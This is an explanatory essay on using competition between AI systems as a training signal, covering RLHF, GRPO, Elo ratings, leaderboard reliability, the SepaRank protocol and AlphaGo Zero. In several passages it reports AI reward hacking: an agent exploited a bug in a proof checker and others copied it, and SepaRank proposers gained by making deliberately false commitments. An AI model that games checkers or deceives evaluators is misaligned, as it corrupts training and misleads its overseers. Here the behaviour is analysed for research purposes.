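# Competition as a training signal for AI systems whose outputs no one can grade

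## The argument that only competition can train superhuman models

Competition as a training signal means rewarding an AI system for beating other AI systems instead of for meeting a fixed standard. The best-known case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Some researchers expect language models to need something similar. Developers improve these models by scoring their answers, and the researchers worry that this will stop working once graders cannot tell a very good answer from a slightly better one. A contest between two models would still produce a winner, which developers could reward.

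The strongest form of this worry is the claim that once a model is better than its graders, it can learn only from competition. The argument for this claim has five steps, some much more certain than others, and they are easier to follow if one knows how training works.

### From scores to learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. The model, called the policy during training, receives a prompt and writes one or more answers. A grader, which is whatever scores the answers, gives each one a number called the reward. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes this change as slow and spread over a very large number of rounds. No one has to show the model a correct answer, so what it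 learns depends on the grader.

Some graders are judges, meaning people or models that read an answer and form an opinion of it. A clever answer can fool a judge. Other graders are checkers, meaning mechanical procedures such as the rules of Go, unit tests for code, or software that verifies a proof line by line.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on judges. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that happens to share its title with Lambert's book, set out the usual steps. Developers first train the model to imitate answers that people have written. Then they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. In one of the survey's examples the question is who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the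 second. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a network that assigns a number r to any answer. The standard formula for the fit is

P(people prefer a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference in reward between two answers into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change the probabilities. In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce answers with high r, with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. RLHF therefore begins with comparisons, but in that step the reward model scores each answer individually.

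In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model replaces the human judges. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker instead of a judge to supply the reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that RLVR is meant to stop the policy from gaming a reward model, but that it suits mathematics and code and does not extend to tasks that are hard to verify.

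This gaming is called reward hacking, where the training score rises although the model does the intended task no better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes the typical pattern, in which the reward model's scores rise while quality, measured by a separate reference, declines. When the policy raises its score by exploiting a judge's errors, this can be called judge hacking. Models can also exploit flaws in automated checkers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case study in which a group of AI agents worked on increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick.

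### Why four equal scores teach nothing

A popular training method makes it easy to see what the grader has to deliver. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer counts for as much as it beats the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, found that most RLVR systems used it, among them the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The formula is

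A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where r_i is the score of answer i and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. The result A_i, the advantage, sets the direction and the strength of the push on that answer.

If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. If all four answers get the same score, whether a high 0.9 or a low 0.1, each score equals the mean and all four advantages are zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) With zero advantages, the model learns nothing from the prompt, even if one answer is actually far better than the others.

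This happens often. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, on scores from a judge model that used a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. In a first experiment, training alternated on a fixed schedule between improving the answers and improving the rubrics. At step 200, every answer had the same score in 32% of the groups. That share stayed just under 30% for most of the run and reached 44% at step 1,000. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the model's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. In a later run with the researchers' own method, 24.5% of 32,653 groups were tied. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every answer scored 0.8 or higher, so nearly all the ties came from answers that satisfied the rubric.

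So a fixed standard does stop distinguishing between a model's answers as the model improves, but that doesn't show that the grader has reached the limit of its competence. Equal scores can come from a loose rubric, from four answers that really are alike, or from a problem that the model now solves every time. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) documents the last case, which can occur without any failing in the grader. By step 80 of a training run, 443 further prompts had become too easy to be useful, while accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 22% to 33%. The paper's remedy, which needed no opponent, was to build negative examples for the solved prompts so that the good answers could again be compared with worse ones.

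### The five premises

Two terms help to state the argument. Absolute evaluation scores one output by itself against a fixed standard. Relative evaluation scores an output, or a whole model, only by how it fares against others. The case for competition as the sole route past human level then goes like this:

1. Training needs a signal that separates better outputs from worse ones.
2. A grader that scores outputs singly stops separating them once they pass its competence.
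3. Comparison with an opponent that also improves keeps separating them.
4. Winning more often means being better at what we want.
5. No other signal does this.

If the first three premises are true, competition never stops producing a training signal. If the fourth is also true, that signal is worth training on. Without the fifth, the premises would support using competition, but not the conclusion that only competition works.

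**Premise 1** requires more than unequal scores, though the GRPO example makes it look like plain arithmetic. A grader that assigned marks at random would also produce unequal scores. The method of Chen and colleagues comes close to this problem. When a rubric fails to separate answers, they train the model to write new rubrics, and reward a rubric for widening the gap between two stored answers in the order the old rubric ranked them. If the old scores were tied, a fixed tie-breaking rule sets the order. Learning can then resume even though no one has established which answer was better. The method still beat the strongest fixed-schedule rival on all eight benchmarks in the comparison, so the restored differences must have carried some real information.

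**Premise 2** has a formal version in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), which models an evaluator by what it can tell apart. Let P(s) be what the evaluator perceives of an answer s. The score it gives is some function g of P(s). If two answers s and s′ look the same to the evaluator, then P(s) = P(s′), so g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)) and they get the same score. Mahran adds that this happens without warning, since a pass from an evaluator too coarse for the task looks just like a pass from an adequate one. More effort from the model under test doesn't help, and the only remedy is a sharper evaluator or several with different blind spots.

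The proof is trivial and the conclusion solid, but it concerns what a grader can tell apart, whereas premise 2 is about competence. A proof checker can distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones at any depth, even though it could not find a deep proof itself. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts released in a single batch, many of them formalized in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Few people could have written that work, but a checker can still grade the formalized part. Premise 2 as it stands is therefore false for checkers, at least where the task is to produce a valid proof rather than, say, an interesting one.

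The argument is much more plausible for judges. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, hold a version of it in which human judgment sets the ceiling. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to where its ceiling lies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared judge models that reason before they answer with judge models that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on stored examples, but the order often reversed when a policy trained against them. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the reward model with by far the best result on a benchmark for graders, 86.4 against 49.2 for their own rubric writer, produced the weakest policy of all the methods they compared.

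The boldest statement of **Premise 3** is in an email that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on June 12, 2017, while the lab was building a program to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal dispute with Elon Musk. Sutskever called self-play, the training of a model against copies or earlier versions of itself, "magical". He wrote that however smart the agents are, their surroundings will provide "the exact level of challenge", because an agent can do well only by outsmarting the others. Children find each other's company challenging, he wrote, and superintelligences of comparable ability would too. He concluded that the solution to self-play was to become more intelligent "without bound". A month later he predicted that, given enough computing power, two to four years of experiments in a competitive simulation would turn up the right algorithm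 for general intelligence.

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Elo-Evolve*. They also accept premise 2, saying that static reward models have trouble telling answers apart as the policy improves. Their policy earns a reward of 1 when a judge model prefers its answer to an opponent's answer to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. The GRPO formula turns these rewards into advantages. For example, two wins and two losses in a group of four give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

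Four wins, however, also give zero, just like four scores of 0.9. If each answer wins independently with probability p, the chance that all four win or all four lose is p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴. This is 12.5% against an equal opponent and 81% against one that the policy beats 95% of the time. Relative evaluation therefore also saturates unless the opponent keeps pace with the policy. Zhao and colleagues address this by tracking each model's Elo rating and favoring opponents rated close to the policy. Elo ratings are fitted to wins and losses, and only the differences between players' ratings have meaning.

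Their opponents didn't learn, though. They were three existing models whose answers the researchers had generated and stored in advance. The policy could improve until it matched the strongest of the three, but beyond that it would have begun to win nearly every comparison and learn very little. *Elo-Evolve* therefore doesn't test Premise 3, which requires an opponent that improves without limit. Mahran's result also still applies, because a judge picks the winner. If a judge can't tell A followed by B from B followed by A, it has to pick the same position both times, whichever answer is there.

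**Premise 4** is the first that doesn't rest on arithmetic, and the argument's own supporters hedge on it. Zhao and colleagues automatically give a reward of 0 to any answer that runs more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, to keep the policy from exploiting a judge's possible bias toward length. The rule is sensible, but by adopting it they concede that an answer can win without being better. The Dota program had a related weakness. Sutskever reported in July 2017 that it had beaten OpenAI's best test player but that people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly".

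By November 2025 Sutskever, now head of Safe Superintelligence, had become much more reserved about self-play. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why there were no public proposals for this kind of self-play with language models. Sutskever answered that self-play had interested him because it creates models using computing power without data, which is attractive to anyone who thinks data is the ultimate bottleneck. But he finds the older form, in which agents compete directly, "too narrow". It develops negotiation, conflict, certain social skills and strategizing, and he thinks it is useful to people who care about those.

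In the second half of his answer, he said self-play "did find a home" in a different form. His examples were debate, in which models argue against each other before a weaker judge; prover-verifier setups, in which one model produces solutions and another examines them; and language-model judges with an incentive to find mistakes. He also thought competition could make models less alike, since an agent that sees its rivals taking one approach has a reason to try another.

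Sutskever's remarks only weakly support premise 2, because his stated reason for liking self-play in 2025 was a shortage of data, which is a separate problem from graders who can't keep up. His complaint about narrowness bears directly on premise 4, because a contest trains whatever helps a model win it. The newer setups he names answer this complaint by having models compete over the quality of real work, but they again require someone or something to assess that work.

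### The evaluation problem, and who claims what

**Premise 5** has the fewest defenders. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give the most careful account of the difficulty behind it. They ask how AI might develop from human-level general intelligence (AGI) to systems more capable than large human organizations (ASI), and they list an "Evaluation Problem" among the possible bottlenecks. Progress toward ASI would need feedback that developers can scale up fast, that gives a dense numerical signal for *general* intelligence, and that still works when the system is superhuman.

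Genewein and colleagues think present methods fail in more than one way. Strong optimization uses up static benchmarks, and progress levels off. Worse, systems fit themselves to bugs and accidental correlations in the evaluator. Once systems are superhuman, their answers cannot be compared with human solutions, and people cannot grade them, "or at least not at the required bandwidth". That qualification makes the position milder than premise 2, since it allows that people could grade a superhuman answer given a month, which is too slow for a training run that produces thousands of answers an hour. They think that without a solution, AI systems that improve their own successors may stall or degenerate.

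The paper proposes two remedies. Developers could automate the creation of benchmarks, or they could set open-ended goals whose achievement is measurable, such as general scientific progress. Contests fall under the first, as "adversarial evaluations in zero-sum settings" (in a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss). The same list includes large-scale benchmarks built on data compression or reinforcement learning, and loops in which one system sets problems for another to solve. Open-ended goals provide feedback only rarely, which makes evaluation slow and noisy. According to the paper, nobody knows how to turn any of these approaches into a finite and usable set of tests for general superhuman intelligence. The paper treats competition as one candidate among several, which falls far short of premise 5.

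The five-premise argument is a reconstruction, because none of these sources asserts all five premises. Zhao and colleagues assert that single scores stop discriminating and that matched opponents don't. Sutskever made the claim about opponents in 2017 and put no limit on it. Genewein and colleagues describe the problem but leave the solution open.

A defender of the argument could also point to a gap in the research. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey, found that studies of self-play with language models cluster in domains where a program can verify the result, and that open-ended tasks such as creative writing or proposing scientific hypotheses have received little attention. Single scores are most likely to fail on those open-ended tasks, and a contest on them has no rules for deciding who won.

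## Absolute and relative evaluation, and who decides the winner

An evaluation is relative if the same output's score can change when the outputs it competes with change, and absolute if it can't. Unit tests are absolute because they pass or fail a program regardless of what other programs exist. A chess result is relative because play that beats a beginner can lose to a master.

GRPO, the group-based training method described earlier, is hard to classify. An answer's advantage is relative because it depends on the other answers in its group, but the scores used to compute it may be absolute. Suppose unit tests grade four programs and two pass. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same numbers that *Elo-Evolve* would get from two wins and two losses against an opponent. But the unit tests checked each program alone, and subtracting the group's average afterwards can't add a difference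 that they missed. Whether the evaluation is absolute or relative therefore has to be judged from the grader's verdict, before the optimizer processes it.

A win rate against a fixed reference answer has the opposite problem. Although it comes from a contest, the reference never changes, so it works as a fixed standard and saturates. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 22 models and 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the anchor, the opponent that all the others face, and letting AI judges pick the winners. On about 500 of the prompts, the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model, so those comparisons gave no information about how the others ranked. Very weak anchors were also uninformative, because they lost to all the others too often, and middling ones worked best. For a policy in training,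 no anchor stays middling for long, which was also the problem with the stored opponents in *Elo-Evolve*.

Another weakness of absolute verdicts from people is that their standards can change. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The last option is an absolute verdict, while the others are relative. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and within the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

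The rise also appeared when the researchers followed individual voters over time and when they controlled for the kind of prompt. So voters apparently became harder to satisfy as AI improved, while their sense of which answer was better did not change. This favors relative evaluation because the voters' standards shifted, not because the models had become too capable for them to judge.

### What an Elo rating measures

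To turn wins and losses into ratings, most leaderboards rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every player a positive strength p and assumes that

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in 75% of games. The Elo rating is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 · log₁₀(p) plus any constant, and with it the formula becomes

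P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the Elo system, players with equal ratings have even odds of winning. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time, and a player with a 400-point lead has odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to fit reward models in RLHF, with answers in place of players.

Chess federations update ratings after each game. If E is the score that the formula predicted for player A and S is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), A's new rating is R_A + K(S − E), where R_A is the old rating and K sets the step size. With K = 16, beating an equal opponent earns 8 points, while beating someone rated 400 points lower earns only about 1.5. Later games partly override earlier ones, which makes sense for people because their strength changes. A finished language model doesn't change, so the order of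 its games only adds noise to its rating. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 games between two closely matched models and found that a single ordering could rank the worse one higher. Averaging over at least 100 reshuffled orderings stabilized the ratings. Chatbot Arena avoids the problem by fitting all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable.

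Only differences between ratings matter, as with reward-model scores, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. Someone therefore has to choose the zero point arbitrarily. Chatbot Arena did so by assigning the model Mixtral-8x7B a score of 1,114, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. For the same reason, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* warns against subtracting ratings from different arenas.

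Elo ratings measure players only against each other, so the scale has no top. A newcomer that beats the current leader 76% of the time lands 200 points above it, and the next newcomer can do the same. For the same reason, a rating alone doesn't show how good a player is. Ten beginners who play only one another could end up with the same ratings as ten grandmasters who do the same. A model playing an exact copy of itself wins half its games however much both have improved, so developers can see progress only if they keep old versions and test new ones against them.

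Large gaps are also hard to measure directly. A lead of 800 points means 99% wins and a lead of 1,200 means 99.9%, and telling these apart takes hundreds of games. In practice, evaluators add up smaller gaps instead. If A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, the rating model predicts that A beats C 99% of the time, even if the two never meet.

That prediction can be wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock, one who always picks paper and one who always picks scissors would all get the same rating after an equal number of games. The formula would then give each pairing even odds, although every result is certain in advance. AI judges produce milder versions of this. In an example from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The formula would predict that GPT-4-Turbo also beat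 Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the judge's verdicts didn't match that prediction. Full cycles in the models' overall results were rare in that study, but inconsistencies became more common as the models got closer in strength, and they made the rankings depend on which baseline the researchers chose.

### Why Elo gains don't show how fast ability grows

Suppose a model gains exactly 100 Elo points a year on an opponent that never changes. Its progress can be written down in three ways, all of them correct:

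| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the progress of chess programs is roughly linear in Elo points, exponential in the odds of beating a fixed player, and slowing down in win rate. Papers often describe this progress as only linear, but they could equally call it exponential. Ord's broader worry is that even people who agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence would still have no agreed way to assign numbers to them. A straight Elo curve is therefore no evidence that ability grows at a constant rate, or that it is about to take off.

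The Arena votes show clear improvement in the models by a relative measure but none by an absolute one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against an average one from May 2023, which corresponds to a lead of about 220 Elo points. Over the same period, the share of visitors' votes across the whole site that judged "both are bad", an absolute verdict, went from 19.4% to 20.6%. Neither number measures how much more useful work the newer models could do.

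### How reliable the ratings are

Rankings at the top of a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. Both were odd losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it moved from second place to first. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

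This fragility is less alarming than it sounds, because it arises when two leaders are nearly tied and nobody knows which is better. It isn't peculiar to language models either, since the same search needed only 17 of 109,892 basketball games to change the top team in an NBA dataset. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports a similar search that also reversed votes and added new ones. Making the new order hold up beyond the ratings' margins of error took about 13 times as many changes on average, though in several datasets this was still possible within the allowed number of changes. Randomly chosen changes barely moved the overall rankings, so the results matter most where someone has a motive to pick the votes, as with companies that try to game public leaderboards.

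Replacing people with AI judges adds a different kind of error. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight AI judges rate 55 models from the Arena and compared the results with ratings from human votes. The judges put the models in mostly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but misjudged the distances between them. Their ratings were off by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average, depending on the judge. If two models were truly equal, an error of that size in the gap between them would change the forecast chance of one beating the other from 50% to between 54% and 59%.

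The judges also tended to rate strong models too high and weak ones too low. Kargi and Salinas attribute this to counting every win the same, whether the preference was slight or strong. When they converted the judge's score differences into win probabilities before fitting the ratings, the average error fell to 17.9 points.

When a judge decides the winner, a model's Elo rating depends on the judge as well as the players. On the Arena-Hard leaderboard, Google's Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79% with one judge and 49% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The reported margins of error were about two points because they covered only random variation in the prompts, not the choice of judge.

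### Four ways to decide a contest

Every contest needs a way to decide the winner, and arguments for competition often leave this out. In Go, a checker applies the rules to determine who won, as reliably for two superhuman programs as for two children. Go is also unusual in that winning is the whole task. The rules can't be used to grade a single move or a single player, so absolute evaluation isn't really available, and DeepMind's self-play programs did without it.

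In chatbot arenas, a judge simply states a preference between two answers. Comparing answers is often easier than grading them, but seeing two at once doesn't make the judge more competent. If the judge can't see what makes one answer better, the vote will depend on something else, such as how long or confident the answers are. Training on such votes, for instance through tournaments between a model's own answers, is limited in the same way.

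A judge also decides the winner of a debate, but only after each side has had the chance to attack the other's case. These attacks are meant to reveal flaws the judge would never have found alone. The opponent therefore gives the judge information about the other side's case, whereas in an arena it only supplies a second answer.

Models can also set each other problems whose answers a checker can verify, as in two recent systems. The Token Games uses logic puzzles written as executable programs, and MathDuels has models both write and solve mathematical problems. The checker keeps the grading accurate, and the competition produces increasingly hard problems. Each solution is still judged in absolute terms, so the evaluation is relative mainly in which problems the models face.

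These differences matter for premise 3 of the five-premise argument, which is that comparison with an improving opponent keeps separating better outputs from worse. When a checker decides the winner, this is plausible as long as the opponent keeps up. When a judge decides, the judge must also remain able to tell the contestants apart, an ability that judges are expected to lose under premise 2.

### An attempt to do without a judge

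*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest explicit case for relative measurement. It argues that the difficulty of testing superhuman systems is inherent to absolute scales. Its reason differs somewhat from premise 2, because it focuses less on marking the answers than on the examiner's ability to write questions that are hard, verifiable and able to distinguish between strong systems. It proposes that the models should write the questions.

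The companion post *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale* also argues against using a judge, because a judge model would have to be at least as capable as the contestants and hard to manipulate, so appointing one only shifts the problem to the judge. Supporters of debate would dispute the first requirement. Simple duels don't work, because a model can win with questions that stump its opponent without testing its intelligence, such as asking "What number am I thinking of?" or multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors.

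In the SepaRank protocol, one model, the proposer, writes a question with two possible answers and commits to one of them. Several other models, the solvers, each report a probability that a given answer is the committed one. Each solver's penalty is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, with the proposer's commitment counting as the outcome. A solver that reports 0.9 for an answer loses 0.01 if the proposer committed to that answer and 0.81 if it committed to the other. A solver that reports 0.5 loses 0.25 either way.

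The proposer scores higher the more the solvers' probabilities differ, which can be measured by their variance. If five solvers all report 0.5, the variance is zero. If three report 1 and two report 0, it is 0.24, the maximum for five solvers. This rule is meant to remove the reward for trick questions. For example, nobody can know what number the proposer is thinking of, so sensible solvers all report the same middling probability and the proposer gets nothing. Each model's results as proposer and as solver are put on a common scale and count equally toward its total.

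No one has to establish the true answer. A mechanical rule computes the scores, as in Go, but it checks the solvers' forecasts against a commitment that may be false.

Han and colleagues tested the protocol on 11 models from five companies, in ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers per question. In one version the proposers wrote short Python programs and committed to an output, and in the other they wrote questions in plain English. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and the much older GPT-4o mini came last. The scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on existing benchmarks, but only at 0.70 with the AIME mathematics competition and 0.61 with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems. The researchers call the results preliminary and acknowledge wide margins of error.

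The high correlation is encouraging, but it is a modest test. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and almost any sensible measure would rank those two correctly. The benchmarks are also human-written and absolute, the kind that SepaRank is supposed to replace when they stop working. Agreement with them shows that SepaRank works where they still work. The claim at issue is that it keeps working beyond that point, and it's hard to see how anyone could check that by comparing it with benchmarks.

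A more specific problem is that the game rewards dishonesty. In the Python version, 87% of commitments matched what the program returned, but false commitments earned proposers 2.4 times as much as honest ones. The post suggests that false commitments split the solvers into those that worked out the answer and those that expected a trick. GPT-5.5, the overall winner, was also the least honest proposer. Claude Opus 4.8 placed lower than expected, largely because it wrote helpful programs. It added comments to 92% of them and committed honestly 97.5% of the time, which made its questions too easy for solvers to disagree about.

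Some solvers responded by basing their answers on the proposer's past behavior instead of the question. One model repeatedly submitted the question "Is the current year 2025?" and always committed to yes. Kimi K2.7 picked up the pattern and reported complete certainty, whatever the true date. Another question was whether the solver's own player name was on a list, so truthful solvers could disagree because they had different names. The argument against trick questions also depends on solvers being well calibrated, but GPT-4o mini was confidently wrong so often that it would have done better by always reporting 0.5.

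Predicting a deceptive opponent takes intelligence, so SepaRank can still be a useful measure. It was built only for measurement, and no model learned from its score in these games. Using it as a training reward would be much riskier, because reinforcement learning would push every proposer toward the false commitments that scored highest.

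## Self-play in games, where the rules decide

Board games are the most favorable case for premise 3, the claim that comparison with an improving opponent keeps separating better outputs from worse ones. The rules determine the result correctly however strong the players are, so no judge has to be skilled enough to evaluate their play. If the premise failed here, it would be unlikely to hold for essays or research plans.

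### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

DeepMind's first Go programs learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, used no human games. DeepMind (2017) announced that the program had started from random play and learned only by playing against itself.

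Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move (p) and a forecast of the result (v), on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training then repeats four steps.

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using p to pick moves worth exploring and v to assess the positions they lead to. The moves that the search visits most often get the highest values in a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than p.
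2. At the end of each game, the program applies the scoring rules and records the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. An optimizer adjusts the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games, so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play in step 1.

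The quantity that the optimizer reduces in step 3 is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small.

In this formula, the result of a game rewards moves only indirectly, by improving the forecast. A better forecast improves the search, which gives the network better moves to imitate. AlphaGo Zero therefore got detailed feedback on every move, even though each game produced only one win or loss. The search requires perfect knowledge of the rules because it simulates what would happen after each move. AlphaGo Zero's success therefore isn't due to competition alone, and a model that writes an essay has nothing comparable to search through.

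AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, and after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 in an internal tournament, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan. The closest rival, at 4,858, was AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero won their match 89–11. Its 327-point rating lead predicts an 87% win rate, close to the match result, even though the match allowed far more thinking time than the tournament.

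Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

### Why the signal lasts

A contest teaches most when the two sides are evenly matched. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let p now stand for the learner's chance of winning. The average result is p. As in GRPO, what pushes the weights is how far a result departs from the average. A win departs from it by 1 − p and happens with probability p, while a loss departs from it by p and happens with probability 1 − p. The average squared departure, or variance, is

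p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 for a player that wins half its games, 0.09 for one that wins 90%, and about 0.01 for one that wins 99%.

Under the Elo formula, the slope of the curve that turns a rating lead into a win rate p is proportional to p(1 − p), so a small gain in skill raises the win rate about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, conclude that training against a much weaker opponent gives no learning signal. Self-play avoids this problem because a copy of the learner is always about as strong as the learner.

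Even odds don't guarantee that there is anything to learn, though. A bet on a coin toss also has a variance of 0.25, and neither bettor will ever improve. Self-play also stops helping once both players are perfect. In tic-tac-toe, two perfect players always draw, so their games give no signal. Sutskever's phrase "without bound" leaves out this limit, which the game sets. In Go the limit is very distant, since perfect play is far beyond any computer.

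### Opponents that set each other harder tasks

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, use a thought experiment to explain what an opponent adds. Suppose someone plays Go alone, with only black stones, and tries to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player joins with white stones, the game becomes complex enough for millions of people to spend a lifetime thinking about it.

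"Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" coined the term autocurriculum for a sequence of challenges that learners create by adapting to each other. When one player finds a better strategy, the other faces a new problem, and solving it creates a new problem for the first. No one has to design the tasks, which addresses what the paper calls the "problem problem", the difficulty of inventing enough interesting environments to train agents in.

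Simple contests can produce complex skills. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) put simulated ant-like and human-like bodies into four games with simple physics, including sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout. The agents learned to tackle, duck, block and fool their opponents, although the rewards did not specify any of these skills. Sutskever was one of the researchers, and the paper repeats the argument of his email from that summer.

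But competition alone wasn't enough to start the learning. A body that moves its limbs at random almost never wins a sumo match, so the researchers also used absolute evaluation, rewarding basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and phased this out over the first 10–15% of training. Training against the newest version of the opponent also went badly, because one side would pull ahead early and the other never recovered. A player that always loses has the same problem as one that always wins, since p(1 − p) is zero when p is either 0 or 1. Choosing random older versions as opponents made training more stable and produced more robust agents.

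*Neural MMO* (2019), a paper about a virtual world shared by many agents, describes competition as a "curriculum magnifier" that can only build on what the environment offers, just as jungles produce more biodiversity than deserts. Go offers far more to build on than tic-tac-toe.

### When beating the last opponent isn't progress

Self-play assumes that a player who beats the latest version would also beat all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. It can fail in non-transitive games, the simplest example being rock-paper-scissors. A learner whose opponent plays rock will switch to paper. Its next opponent is a copy that plays paper, so it switches to scissors, and after that to rock. It has beaten every opponent it trained against and is back where it began. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that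 "endlessly chases its own tail".

So a training signal can last forever without making the system better overall, and premise 3 doesn't rule this out. How serious this is depends on how much real games resemble rock-paper-scissors.

Balduzzi and colleagues show how to separate the two kinds of structure. Let φ(v, w) measure how strongly player v is favored over player w, with positive values when v tends to win. In a purely transitive game there is a rating f such that

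φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

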